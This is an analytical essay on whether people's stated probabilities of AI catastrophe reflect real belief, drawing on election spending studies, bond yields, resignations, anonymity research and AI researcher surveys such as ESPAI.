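Suppose a survey found that the people who worry most about AI also give the highest probabilities of catastrophe. They might worry because they think a catastrophe is likely, which would be a sensible reaction. They might think it likely because they are worried, as the affect heuristic suggests. Or both answers might express a general attitude to AI, in which case the percentage would add almost no information to the worry rating.

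Researchers could test whether beliefs drive worry or worry drives stated probabilities by changing one and measuring the other. If credible evidence that AI systems are easier to control lowers people's estimates first and their worry afterwards, belief is probably driving worry. If a frightening film with no new information raises estimates, worry is driving the answers, though perhaps not the beliefs. To test whether answers express a general attitude toward AI, researchers could ask for probabilities that worried people have no reason to exaggerate, such as the chance that AI passes a particular technical test next year. People only expressing dislike of AI might give a low number, because success would make AI look good, while people who fear powerful AI might sincerely give a high one.

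In the XPT, participants who gave a high probability to one threat to humanity tended to give high probabilities to the others. A general tendency to worry would produce this pattern. If a forecaster is alarmed by AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases alike, her numbers may reflect her temperament more than the details of each threat.

But sincere beliefs that apply to every threat would do the same. A forecaster who thinks a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation after almost anything will give low probabilities throughout, and one who thinks modern societies are fragile will give high ones. The threats are also connected, since an AI system might start a nuclear war or help someone design a virus. Anyone who becomes more worried about AI for these reasons should raise their other estimates too.

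Habits with numbers could also be responsible. Suppose two forecasters both think AI is four times as dangerous as nuclear war. One says 4% and 1%, and the other, who is more comfortable with small numbers, says 0.04% and 0.01%. Among many such forecasters, those who gave higher estimates for AI would also give higher ones for nuclear war, even if they all agreed about which was more dangerous and by how much. The public's switch from percentages to odds showed how far such habits can move an estimate.

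Asking forecasters about other rare events would help to separate these explanations. If those with high extinction estimates also overestimate the chances of both dying from a bee sting and winning a lottery, they probably just use high numbers for rare events. If they overestimate bee sting deaths but not lottery wins, fear is a better explanation. If they judge both accurately and still give high estimates for every threat to humanity, they probably really believe humanity could easily die out, and the next step would be to ask them why.

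## Whether people act on the probabilities they state

When someone says the economy is about to collapse and then buys a new car on credit, her friends may doubt that she meant it. People raise the same doubt about those who say AI could kill everyone but keep paying into a pension or building AI. Whether the doubt is fair depends on what a sincere person would have done. Economists have studied American voters most closely to see whether people act on what they say they believe.

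### Spending after elections

When the US presidency changes party, supporters of the winner quickly become more optimistic about the economy and supporters of the loser more pessimistic. If they mean what they tell pollsters, the winner's supporters should start to spend more than the loser's.

Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber reported in 2009 that people do act on the probabilities they state. Using quarterly figures for taxable sales in American counties, they found that spending after an election depended on how many of a county's voters had backed the winner. McGrath (2017), in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen*, reanalysed their data and found that the relationship disappeared when she left out Texas in 1996. She also found no effect in data she collected on the next two presidential elections. She concluded that partisans probably see the economy in much the same way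 and use survey questions to support their party.

Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2015), in *Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, combined a national consumer survey with county records of voting, new car purchases and credit card spending. They estimated that when the White House changed hands, approval of the government's economic policy fell by 1.4 standard deviations more in a county where nobody had voted for the winner than in one where everybody had. After Barack Obama's victory in 2008, people in counties that had opposed him said they planned to buy fewer cars, but their car purchases and credit card spending didn't change detectably.

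The estimates don't rule out a small effect. For 2008, they rule out an increase of more than 7 percentage points in car sales growth, or 3.4 points in card spending growth, for each standard deviation of extra optimism. Two counties that gave the winner 70% and 30% of their votes would differ in optimism by about 0.56 standard deviations, so their growth could still differ by up to 4 points for car sales and 2 points for card spending.

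Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, again found no effect of partisan optimism on spending after the 2016 election. An article from Chicago Booth, where Sufi works, says that Donald Trump's victory moved optimism three to four times as much as Obama's had. Republicans told Gallup that they were spending 6% more, but by June 2017 car buying had not risen in the counties that voted heavily for Trump.

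What people say about their own spending can therefore be as unreliable as what they say about the economy. Gerber and Huber also surveyed voters just before and just after the 2006 congressional elections, which the Democrats won. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, Democrats raised their planned vacation spending by an average of $286, from $1,400, and Republicans lowered theirs. Nobody checked whether the Democrats then spent more on vacations.

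Some researchers do find changes in actual spending. Kamdar and Ray (2024, *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*) found that spending was higher in areas with more Republican voters in the weeks after the 2016 election. After the 2020 election, Republican households cut their spending relative to Democratic ones, but the pandemic had already pushed the two groups apart, so this result is less certain. CAGE (2019), a research centre at the University of Warwick, describes an analysis of more than 36,000 Americans around the 2000 election, which found that Democrats spent less after George W. Bush won and Republicans went to restaurants more often.

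These results may be compatible with those of Mian and colleagues. Kamdar and Ray mostly measured everyday purchases, which people can change within days, and such a brief change might not show up in car sales. The change also might not reflect a forecast, since a Republican who eats out after an election may just be celebrating. Malka and Adelman argue in *Expressive Survey Responding* that acting on a political commitment has expressive value, just as stating one does.

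Overall, spending seems to change much less than stated expectations do. McGrath's explanation is that people state these expectations partly for show, but there is another.

### Gloomy about the country, calm about the household

A nurse may sincerely believe that a new president will cause a recession but still expect to keep her hospital job, so she has little reason to cancel her holiday.

*Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (Koh, Monninger and Wang, 2026) examined surveys from 12 presidential elections since 1980 and found that many voters seem to think this way. When the White House changed party, Democrats and Republicans reversed their views of the national economy, but their expectations about their own finances and jobs barely moved. People base their spending mainly on their own prospects, so spending could stay flat even if every answer was sincere.

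The surveys rarely recorded which party people supported, so Koh and colleagues inferred it from characteristics such as age, education and income. Where they could check, they were right only 56.7% of the time. Such errors make partisan differences look smaller, and the researchers tried to correct for them in their model. But the errors don't easily explain the contrast, because the same people's views of the national economy did reverse. Koh and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with Kamdar and Ray's data, in which a single scale from optimism to pessimism accounts for most of what people say about both the country and their own finances.

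If Koh and colleagues are right, flat spending is weak evidence about whether partisans believe their forecasts. We can test a belief by looking at behavior only when the belief gives people a reason to act differently, and a belief about extinction may give them even less reason to do so than a belief about a recession.

### What interest rates show

Investors have more to lose than survey respondents, and the prices they pay are some evidence of what they expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon should save less, because savings will be useless if AI kills everyone and unnecessary if it makes everyone rich. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. In an earlier post, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were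 low, and wrote that either investors did not expect such AI within that time or markets were badly wrong.

Low interest rates are stronger evidence against investors expecting a boom than against their having a moderate p(doom). In a standard model of bond prices, a probability *S* of surviving for *h* years multiplies the gross annual return on an *h*-year bond by *S* to the power −1/*h*. A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years multiplies it by 0.8 to the power −1/30, or 1.0075, which adds about three-quarters of a percentage point to the interest rate. A 10% chance adds about a third of a point. If investors were certain that the economy would grow by 30% a year, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for AI that goes well, rates could be around 30 points higher than with no growth. Low rates suggest that few investors expect such growth, but rates could easily be low even if investors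 saw a 10% chance of extinction. A near-term danger would be easier to detect, since a 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add 2.3 points to the ten-year rate.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, found that yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average after AI companies released major new models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In a simplified version of their model, the average release lowered investors' expectations of economic growth, cut the annual probability they gave to "doom" or "bliss" (growth so fast that nobody lacks anything) by about 0.13 percentage points, or did some of both. Bond prices can't be used to tell doom from bliss, because money is worthless after either.

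Doom and bliss are unlikely to explain the whole fall. If the effects of 15 releases added up, they would have cut the annual probability by about two percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2% a year. At 2% a year, the chance that the world ends or becomes a paradise within 30 years is 45%. Lower expectations of growth, or other news that happened to arrive at the same time, seem more plausible explanations.

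Critics also question whether people who expect transformative AI would save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as a much longer life, people might save to afford them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which AI systems take over the work and the people who are richest when the systems arrive control the largest share of them. This gives people a reason to build up wealth beforehand. Interest rates still rise in the model, but a household that saves a lot could be one that expects transformative AI.

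Even a perfect reading of the bond market would reveal only what investors as a whole expect, so it couldn't show whether a particular researcher who says 20% believes it.

### Pensions, children and careers

People sometimes ask why somebody with a high p(doom) still has a pension. Suppose a woman earns $100,000 now, will earn nothing in old age, and always benefits equally from a 1% increase in her spending. Ignoring interest, she saves $50,000 if she is sure to reach old age. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone first, she still saves about $44,000. A friend who looked at her bank statements couldn't tell that the danger had changed her plans, because people's savings differ by far more than this for other reasons.

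Someone who expects a flood can carry her furniture upstairs, but most people can't do anything at home to protect themselves from extinction. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% may still want children, since that leaves an 80% chance that they grow up. Working on AI safety is a more natural response, but only for people with the right skills. Some people also take such jobs because the work is interesting or because their friends do it.

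If a survey asked people with high estimates whether they had changed their savings, careers or family plans because of AI, their answers would be unverified too, like the Republicans' claims to Gallup. Researchers would learn more by comparing changes in people's pension records after their estimates rose with changes in the records of similar people whose estimates stayed the same. Even then, a difference in saving might reflect fear rather than credence.

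### Developers who keep building

Unlike most people, the heads of AI companies can do something about the danger from AI. Yet Growiec and Prettner observe in *The Economics of p(doom)* that those who put the risk at 10% to 25% keep building it. They also calculate that a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity might refuse to build transformative AI unless the risk of extinction could be reduced to zero. A natural conclusion is that the executives don't believe the probabilities they state.

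But an executive can't make the planner's choice, because he controls only one company. Suppose he thinks the risk is 10% if his company stays and 12% if it drops out, because less careful rivals would take its place. If he wants humanity to survive, he should stay, and if an interviewer asks for his p(doom), he should say 10%. He should also stay if the figures were 50% and 52%, because his decision depends on the two-point difference. His willingness to continue is therefore almost no evidence of how large he thinks the danger is.

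His reasoning could still be wrong. His company might speed up the race and raise the risk to 15% instead of lowering it to 10%. If he thinks the chance of this is above 40%, he should drop out. Dropping out might also persuade the others to stop, which could cut the risk to 2%. In that case, he should drop out if he puts the chance of persuading them above 20%. Executives have commercial reasons to judge such chances in their own favour, and they can't all be right that their own company is the most careful. But an executive who deceives himself about his rivals may still sincerely believe the 10% figure.

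Growiec and Prettner liken the race to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone even if everyone would be better off changing together. This suggests a better test than whether a company stops by itself. An executive who says he continues only because of his rivals should welcome a rule that reliably stops every company at once. If he opposes every such rule, his excuse looks weak. But he might sincerely doubt that a particular rule would work, or think that the benefits of AI justify a 10% risk.

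### What a resignation adds

Most people who only talk about doom would not resign over the danger and give up company shares, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity vested. An invented example shows how much resigning this way could add to an employee's credibility. Suppose that half of the employees who state a high p(doom) believe it and half don't. Each year, 5% of the believers resign and give up shares, as do 0.5% of the others, for reasons such as exhaustion or a quarrel with their manager. Believers would then make up 91% of those who resign and 49% of those who stay.

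In this example, a resignation is strong evidence of sincerity, but staying is almost no evidence against it, because most believers stay. They may have a mortgage or think they can make the company safer from the inside. The exact figures depend on the assumed rates, which nobody knows, but the same pattern appears whenever resignations are rare and believers are much more likely to resign than non-believers.

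Giving up shares also costs a believer less. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will die before she can spend the money, her shares are worth 30% less to her than to a colleague who sees no danger. The size of her sacrifice also depends on how much she had already earned and whether she can expect a better job or public attention after leaving.

A resignation doesn't confirm the exact probability she stated. Suppose leaving costs her $1 million, and having helped to cause extinction would be as bad for her as losing $20 million. She should then leave if her credence is above 5%, so she would act the same at 6% as at 60%. A colleague who would also lose $1 million by leaving, but for whom having helped to cause extinction would be only as bad as losing $2 million, wouldn't leave until his credence passed 50%. He might stay with a credence of 40% while she leaves with one of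 10%, so judging their beliefs by their sacrifices would wrongly suggest that hers is the higher credence.

Giving up her shares doesn't make her forecast more accurate either. She may know things about the company's systems that outsiders don't, but the evidence for the danger would be just as strong if she had kept the shares.

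## How anonymity and audience change answers

If people shade their probabilities to please or impress others, they should give different ones when they answer anonymously. Survey researchers have tested for decades whether anonymity changes answers to questions about drugs, sex and crime. Their results give some idea of how much an audience can matter, although stating a p(doom) is quite different from admitting to a crime.

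### Embarrassing questions

Tourangeau and Yan's 2007 review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation. People with something embarrassing to report edit their answers to avoid shame in front of an interviewer or trouble with someone else. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, cite the review's finding that 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use.

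Removing the interviewer usually makes people admit to more. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Yan, 2016) lists seven comparisons between people who spoke to an interviewer and people who answered by post, computer, text message or automated phone call. The second group reported more every time. The difference was 8% for having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, but 81% for having used cocaine and 93% for the number of sexual partners.

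People may shade a number up or down, so a higher number isn't always more honest. Men may exaggerate how many sexual partners they have had, while women may understate it. In an experiment with more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, men's and women's numbers were closer together when no interviewer asked the question. The same could happen with p(doom). Suppose half of a group of researchers add 10 percentage points in public to suit one audience, and the other half subtract 10 to suit another. The public average would be the same as the private one, even though everyone had shaded their number.

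Researchers have also tried to make people more comfortable by telling them the behaviour is common, for example that almost everyone has probably committed vandalism at some time. This increased admissions in eight of the 13 comparisons Yan lists and reduced them in five. A survey on AI could similarly begin by telling people that respected researchers give very high and very low probabilities. But any figures it mentioned could become anchors and change the answers even of people who weren't embarrassed.

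### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments, which hide each person's individual answer, and compared the results with those of direct questions. Direct questions gave figures 4 percentage points lower on average than list experiments when researchers had expected people to hide something, and 12 points higher when they had expected people to exaggerate.

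The bias depends heavily on the topic. People underreported selling their votes by about 8 points and overreported support for authoritarian governments by about 14. Blair and colleagues had expected people to hide racial and religious prejudice, but found almost no bias on average. People may have been honest about their prejudices, or the list experiments may not have reassured them enough to change their answers.

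These averages are also imprecise, because a list experiment is typically about 14 times noisier than a direct question. Blair and colleagues therefore prefer to conclude only that they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points for most topics. Like the partisan effects, these biases can't be used to correct anyone's p(doom), because they are measured in percentages of people.

Their theory carries over better than their numbers do. They argue that a sensitive question biases an answer only if the respondent

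- has some person or group in mind,
- thinks they could work out her answer, at least roughly,
- thinks they would prefer a particular answer, and
- expects a cost if she doesn't give it.

A researcher who states her p(doom) on a podcast may well meet all four conditions. She knows that colleagues will listen, she can guess what they think, and some of them may review her next grant application. In an anonymous survey of thousands of researchers, her colleagues can't discover her answer, so their opinion should matter less. Anonymity doesn't remove every motive, though. Blair and colleagues point out that she may care what she thinks of herself. Someone who thinks of herself as level-headed may not want to write 60% even if nobody will ever see it.

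She may also want to influence the published average, but one answer has little effect in a large survey. If she says 60% instead of 20%, she raises the mean of a 44-person survey by 0.9 percentage points. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered ESPAI's basic extinction question, the same exaggeration would raise the mean by 0.03 points and probably wouldn't move the median.

### Economists who sign their forecasts

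Economic forecasting offers a closer comparison because economists publish some forecasts under their names and give others anonymously. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied 20 years of growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that identifies its forecasters. Hardly any forecasters were more accurate than the group average, yet many regularly departed from it by a wide margin. The size of these departures varied with the forecaster's industry, as one would expect if forecasters were bolder when their employers gained more from publicity.

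*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) used named forecasts from a *Business Week* survey and found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as the economists became older and better established. In 1997, Stark tested an earlier version of this result using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which doesn't attach names to its forecasts, and his results contradicted Lamont's. Anonymity is a natural explanation for the difference, since economists can't build a reputation with forecasts that nobody knows are theirs.

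However, the economists were not randomly assigned to the two surveys, and those who like publicity may be more likely to join a survey that prints their names. People also choose whether to publish a p(doom), and those with striking numbers may be more willing to do so than those who would say "I don't know".

Economic forecasters also find out within a year or two whether they were right. A named forecaster who makes an unusual prediction may become famous if it comes true and risks embarrassment if it doesn't. Someone who publishes a p(doom) can expect neither, and in models of reputation her estimate could be biased either way, so the economists' boldness doesn't tell us which bias to expect in a public p(doom).

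A natural experiment at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, shows another effect of an audience. In 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of the meetings of its interest-rate committee, the FOMC, after a delay of several years. Until then, most committee members had thought nobody outside would ever read what they said. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members discussed before and after the change. They expected the strongest reaction from newer members, who had more of a reputation to build.

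They found signs that members prepared more thoroughly but were also more inclined to conform. Based on a measure of how much members influenced the later discussion, the improvement in preparation seemed to matter more. So a public answer is not always worse than a private one. A researcher whose p(doom) will appear under her name may think about it for a week, while an anonymous respondent may spend ten seconds on it. If their answers differ, hers could be both more considered and more cautious.

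### Two surveys of people who study AI risk

Around 2021, two anonymous surveys asked people who worked on long-term risks from AI how likely a catastrophe was. The surveys went to some of the same organisations, but their results differed widely. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI, ran one of them. The 44 respondents to that survey gave a mean of 40% and a median of 30%. The 75 respondents to the other survey gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10%.

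The definitions make the difference more puzzling. The MIRI employee asked about the future losing most of its potential value because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The other survey asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, including one caused by people misusing it. The second question covers more causes, so one would expect higher answers to it. However, "existential catastrophe" may sound more extreme than a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and some respondents may have read it as extinction.

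The surveys also reached different people. Five respondents to the first survey said they worked at MIRI, and their mean was 80%. Without them, the overall mean falls from 40% to about 35%. The 22 respondents who named an employer other than MIRI gave a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. Their mean is close to the other survey's 23%, but their median is still more than twice that survey's.

The remaining 17 respondents didn't say where they worked, and their mean was 45%. They may have felt freer to give a high number because nobody could guess who they were from their employer. But some of them may have been from MIRI, which would explain the high mean just as well.

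The response scales could also account for some of the difference. People could write any probability in the first survey, while in the second they chose from 33 options starting at 0.0001%, with 14 below 10% and only two above 90%. People can infer from such a list which answers are normal. Yan describes an experiment by Tourangeau and Smith in which people reported their number of sexual partners over five years. The average was 2.6 when the options ran from 0 to "5 and more", 3.1 when people could write any number, and 5.3 when the options went up to "100 and more".

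The MIRI employee suggested that respondents might have given higher numbers because they knew that he put a high probability on AI risk. Some might also have followed an online discussion before they answered. Anonymity wouldn't prevent his opinion from influencing answers. A respondent who admires the survey's author may want to agree with him even if he can't tell which answer is hers. She may also take his opinion as evidence, which would be a sincere reason to raise her estimate.

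But the second survey was also much longer, so it may have attracted people who were more patient or more interested in the subject. The surveys differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much the sponsor contributed.

Some people who discussed the MIRI employee's survey thought that researchers give lower probabilities in public to avoid seeming weird. The survey gave this view some support, since its results were about the fourth highest among some 15 earlier estimates, most of which came from named individuals. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one with 75 respondents, had all produced lower numbers than his. If anonymity had freed people to report high probabilities, those surveys should have produced high numbers too.

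One person in the discussion realized afterwards that, in two conversations with people they thought would be put off by high probabilities, they had given unusually low chances of transformative AI arriving within ten years. They hadn't planned to do this. Yan says that people sometimes edit their answers automatically, so an audience can change a number without the speaker deciding to mislead anyone. But estimates made on the spot vary between conversations anyway, and two conversations are too few to show a pattern.

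### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and a co-author of the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

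Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, surveyed people anonymously before and after the event and could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. For the main question, they used ESPAI's wording about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%".

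The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, a rise of 20 points between midpoints. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of everyone's ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean describes the change better because a few people crossing the 60% line can move the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

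People who had heard less about the subject before the event moved more:

| Previous familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about it. The fall among the experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. People also rated their familiarity after the talk, and some may have decided by then that they had known less than they thought.

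The audience's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The simplest explanation is that the arguments persuaded some people. But the audience had also just spent an hour with a man who thinks building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, among people who had come to hear him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this may have created social pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymity reduces but can't eliminate. The organisers had told people that they would compare answers from before and after the event, so someone who enjoyed the talk could easily guess which result would please the speaker, who co-wrote the study.

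The pattern of answers doesn't show whether persuasion or pressure changed them. Both should affect newcomers most, persuasion because they hadn't heard the arguments before and pressure because they have less of an opinion to defend. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and they think the rise in confidence suggests that people really changed their minds. Their finding fits persuasion well, but someone who wanted to show support for the speaker could also have raised both answers.

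Because both surveys were anonymous, comparing them can't show how anonymity affected the answers. To test whether the change was sincere, an organisation unconnected to the event could ask the same people again a month later. If their estimates stayed up, social pressure at the event would be an unlikely explanation. If they fell back, the original change might have been a show of support, but people might also have forgotten the arguments or heard good replies to them.

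The talk changed attendees' estimates far less than those estimates differed from AI researchers'. The attendees' mean estimate was already 50.5% before Soares spoke, compared with 16.2% for a similar question in ESPAI. They had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and when answering they had to assume that nobody would restrain the AI companies. The answer options may also have raised their estimates, because only two of the seven ranges were below 20%.

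### Assigning anonymity at random

None of these AI surveys randomly assigned people to answer publicly or privately. Researchers could give every participant the same question and response scale, but tell a random half beforehand that their number would be published with their name. They would tell the others that they would keep no record of who gave which answer.

Some people would drop out if they learned they would be named, and they might be the ones with the most unusual views. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers could accept only people who agreed beforehand to have their answers published under their names, then tell a random half that their answers would be anonymous after all. This would exclude people who refuse to be named, probably including many with the most to hide, so the experiment would tend to underestimate the effect of anonymity on the whole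 field.

The standard deviation of answers about extinction might be around 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two groups' means, the researchers would then need about 390 people in each group. ESPAI is large enough for this, but the two surveys from around 2021 were far too small. Comparing means also wouldn't reveal shading in opposite directions. The researchers should therefore check whether the named answers bunch together more than the anonymous ones, and whether people at AI companies respond differently from people at safety organisations.

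Researchers could also vary the audience by telling some of the named participants that their answers would go to a machine-learning conference, and others that their answers would go to a meeting of AI safety researchers. If similar participants gave 8% to the first audience and 20% to the second, that would show that audience affects answers. Telling participants about different sponsors, while keeping the rest of the survey the same, would test the MIRI employee's suggestion.

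If participants don't trust a promise of anonymity, the researcher can ask each of them to roll a die where nobody else can see it. Anyone who rolls a 1 or 2 says whether she agrees that her p(doom) is above 10%, and everyone else says whether she agrees that it is 10% or lower. Nobody else can tell which statement a participant answered, but the researcher can still use the share who agree to estimate how many have a p(doom) above 10%. If 30% of the group do, about 57% should say "agree". This method makes the estimate much less precise. With 300 participants, the standard error is about 9 points, compared with less than 3 for a direct question. *More is not always better* also describes the record of techniques for asking sensitive questions as inconsistent, with the most promising results coming from changing whether an interviewer is present.

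If the named and anonymous groups gave different answers, this would show that the prospect of an audience had changed what people reported. The anonymous answers would probably be better evidence of what people believe, but that would depend on how carefully people had thought. The researchers could check this by recording how long each person took and asking for a short explanation of the number. They could also ask everyone to forecast some events over the next year, to see whether anonymity makes people more accurate or only less careful.

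## Whether AI researchers hide or misjudge one another's views

If many AI researchers worried about extinction but kept quiet because they expected their colleagues to disapprove, each would hear little worry from the others and might conclude that hardly anyone shared it.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell. A p(doom) is a belief rather than a preference, and Kuran calls misrepresenting one's beliefs *knowledge falsification*. The social pressure is much the same in both cases.

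In *pluralistic ignorance*, most members of a group misjudge what most others privately think. Preference falsification often leads to it, but either can occur alone. People in a dictatorship may all praise the leader while knowing that everyone hates him. Students who don't understand a lecture may all keep their hands down and assume that the others followed it, although none of them has said anything false.

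### Ten people who wait for each other

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a tiny change in one person can greatly change what a crowd does, and Kuran applied similar reasoning to revolutions. Suppose ten researchers all privately think AI is dangerous. One will say so whatever the others do. The second will speak once one other person has spoken, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Once the first researcher speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

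Now suppose the second researcher waits for two people to speak instead of one. The first still speaks, but everyone else needs to hear at least two people, so nobody joins her. A visitor would count one worried researcher instead of ten, although nobody's views have changed.

The silence is also easy to break. If one outsider speaks too, two people have spoken, and the other nine follow within a few steps. So public concern can rise suddenly without anyone becoming more worried. It could equally rise because new evidence has made people more worried, and the two cases are hard to tell apart when a frightening incident also prompts somebody to speak first.

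Nobody can observe these thresholds directly, and the model can fit any amount of silence if the thresholds are chosen to match. It therefore shows that members of a profession could hide widespread worry, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are doing so.

### A large misjudgement about climate change

Peter Andre and colleagues measured a misjudgement of this kind in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), using a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would do so.

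Some of this gap may come from exaggeration. People can tell an interviewer they would give money without having to give any, so the true share may be below 69% and the guesses may be more accurate than they seem.

AI researchers have more chances to learn one another's views than strangers in the same country do. They meet at conferences, and AI Impacts has published their answers to survey questions about extremely bad outcomes since 2016. But people can still misjudge a field if they mostly hear from its most outspoken members.

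### High numbers in surveys and few in public

Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI, depending on the question, put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. If the respondents are typical of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited, thousands of those researchers hold this view, far more than have said so in public.

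Anonymity could explain the difference. In the questionnaire for the previous survey, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts promised to keep responses anonymous in the published data.

However, most researchers say little in public about anything. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. Only 18% said they routinely posted on Twitter, and 58% followed it without posting often. The true share of regular posters is probably lower, because many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. A researcher who has never published a p(doom) may never have had an occasion to publish one.

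Some researchers may have reason to expect disapproval if they voice concern about AI risk. Of 671 ESPAI respondents asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 11% answered "almost entirely" and another 44% "to a large extent". A researcher who often hears colleagues say this may keep her own worry to herself. But the question was about people in general, so respondents may have been thinking of the public rather than other researchers.

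Many people also gave a number without having much of a view. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" (described as "I can't remember thinking about this"). People who had never considered the question before the survey can't have been hiding their answers from colleagues.

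### Who answers

The puzzle would shrink if worried researchers were more likely to take part, as may have been the case in all the surveys discussed here. The largest survey is from University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 responses to it from the summer of 2024.

| Survey | Researchers invited or eligible | Responses reported | Share |
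|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL, O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| NLP researchers, Michael and colleagues | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |

AI Impacts compares the 15% response rate for its survey, ESPAI, with a rate of 4% for UCL's, which makes the UCL survey look worse than it was. ESPAI's 15% includes people who started but didn't finish. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey when everyone who started is included. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates were about 14% for ESPAI and 5% for UCL. AI Impacts also paid its respondents, typically $50, whereas UCL paid nothing.

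On ESPAI's basic extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. Those limits would require all non-respondents to fall on the same side of 10%, which is absurd. It is more useful to ask how much response rates would have to differ between people above and below 10% to matter.

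If people who would say 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be 31%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 23%. For it to be 10%, they would have to be eight times as likely, with about 70% of them responding and only 9% of everyone else doing so. Men were about 1.6 times as likely to respond as women, according to AI Impacts' figures. Opinions could affect participation more than gender does, but an eightfold difference seems very unlikely.

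The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had different reasons for distrusting the results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from a doomer's perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected the survey mostly attracted junior people and people keen to be heard.

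Only Dietterich's reason clearly biases the results upwards, because it keeps sceptics out. Van Erven's answers were counted whether or not he regretted them, and busy people like Mitchell may hold any view. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes, so an excess of junior researchers wouldn't have changed that result much. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI ethics. Including them might have changed the results, but she didn't say in which direction.

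AI Impacts replies that few people could have known in advance that the survey would mention extinction. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". People could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering. Even if all of them were sceptics like Dietterich and would have said less than 10%, counting them would lower the 47% only to 40%.

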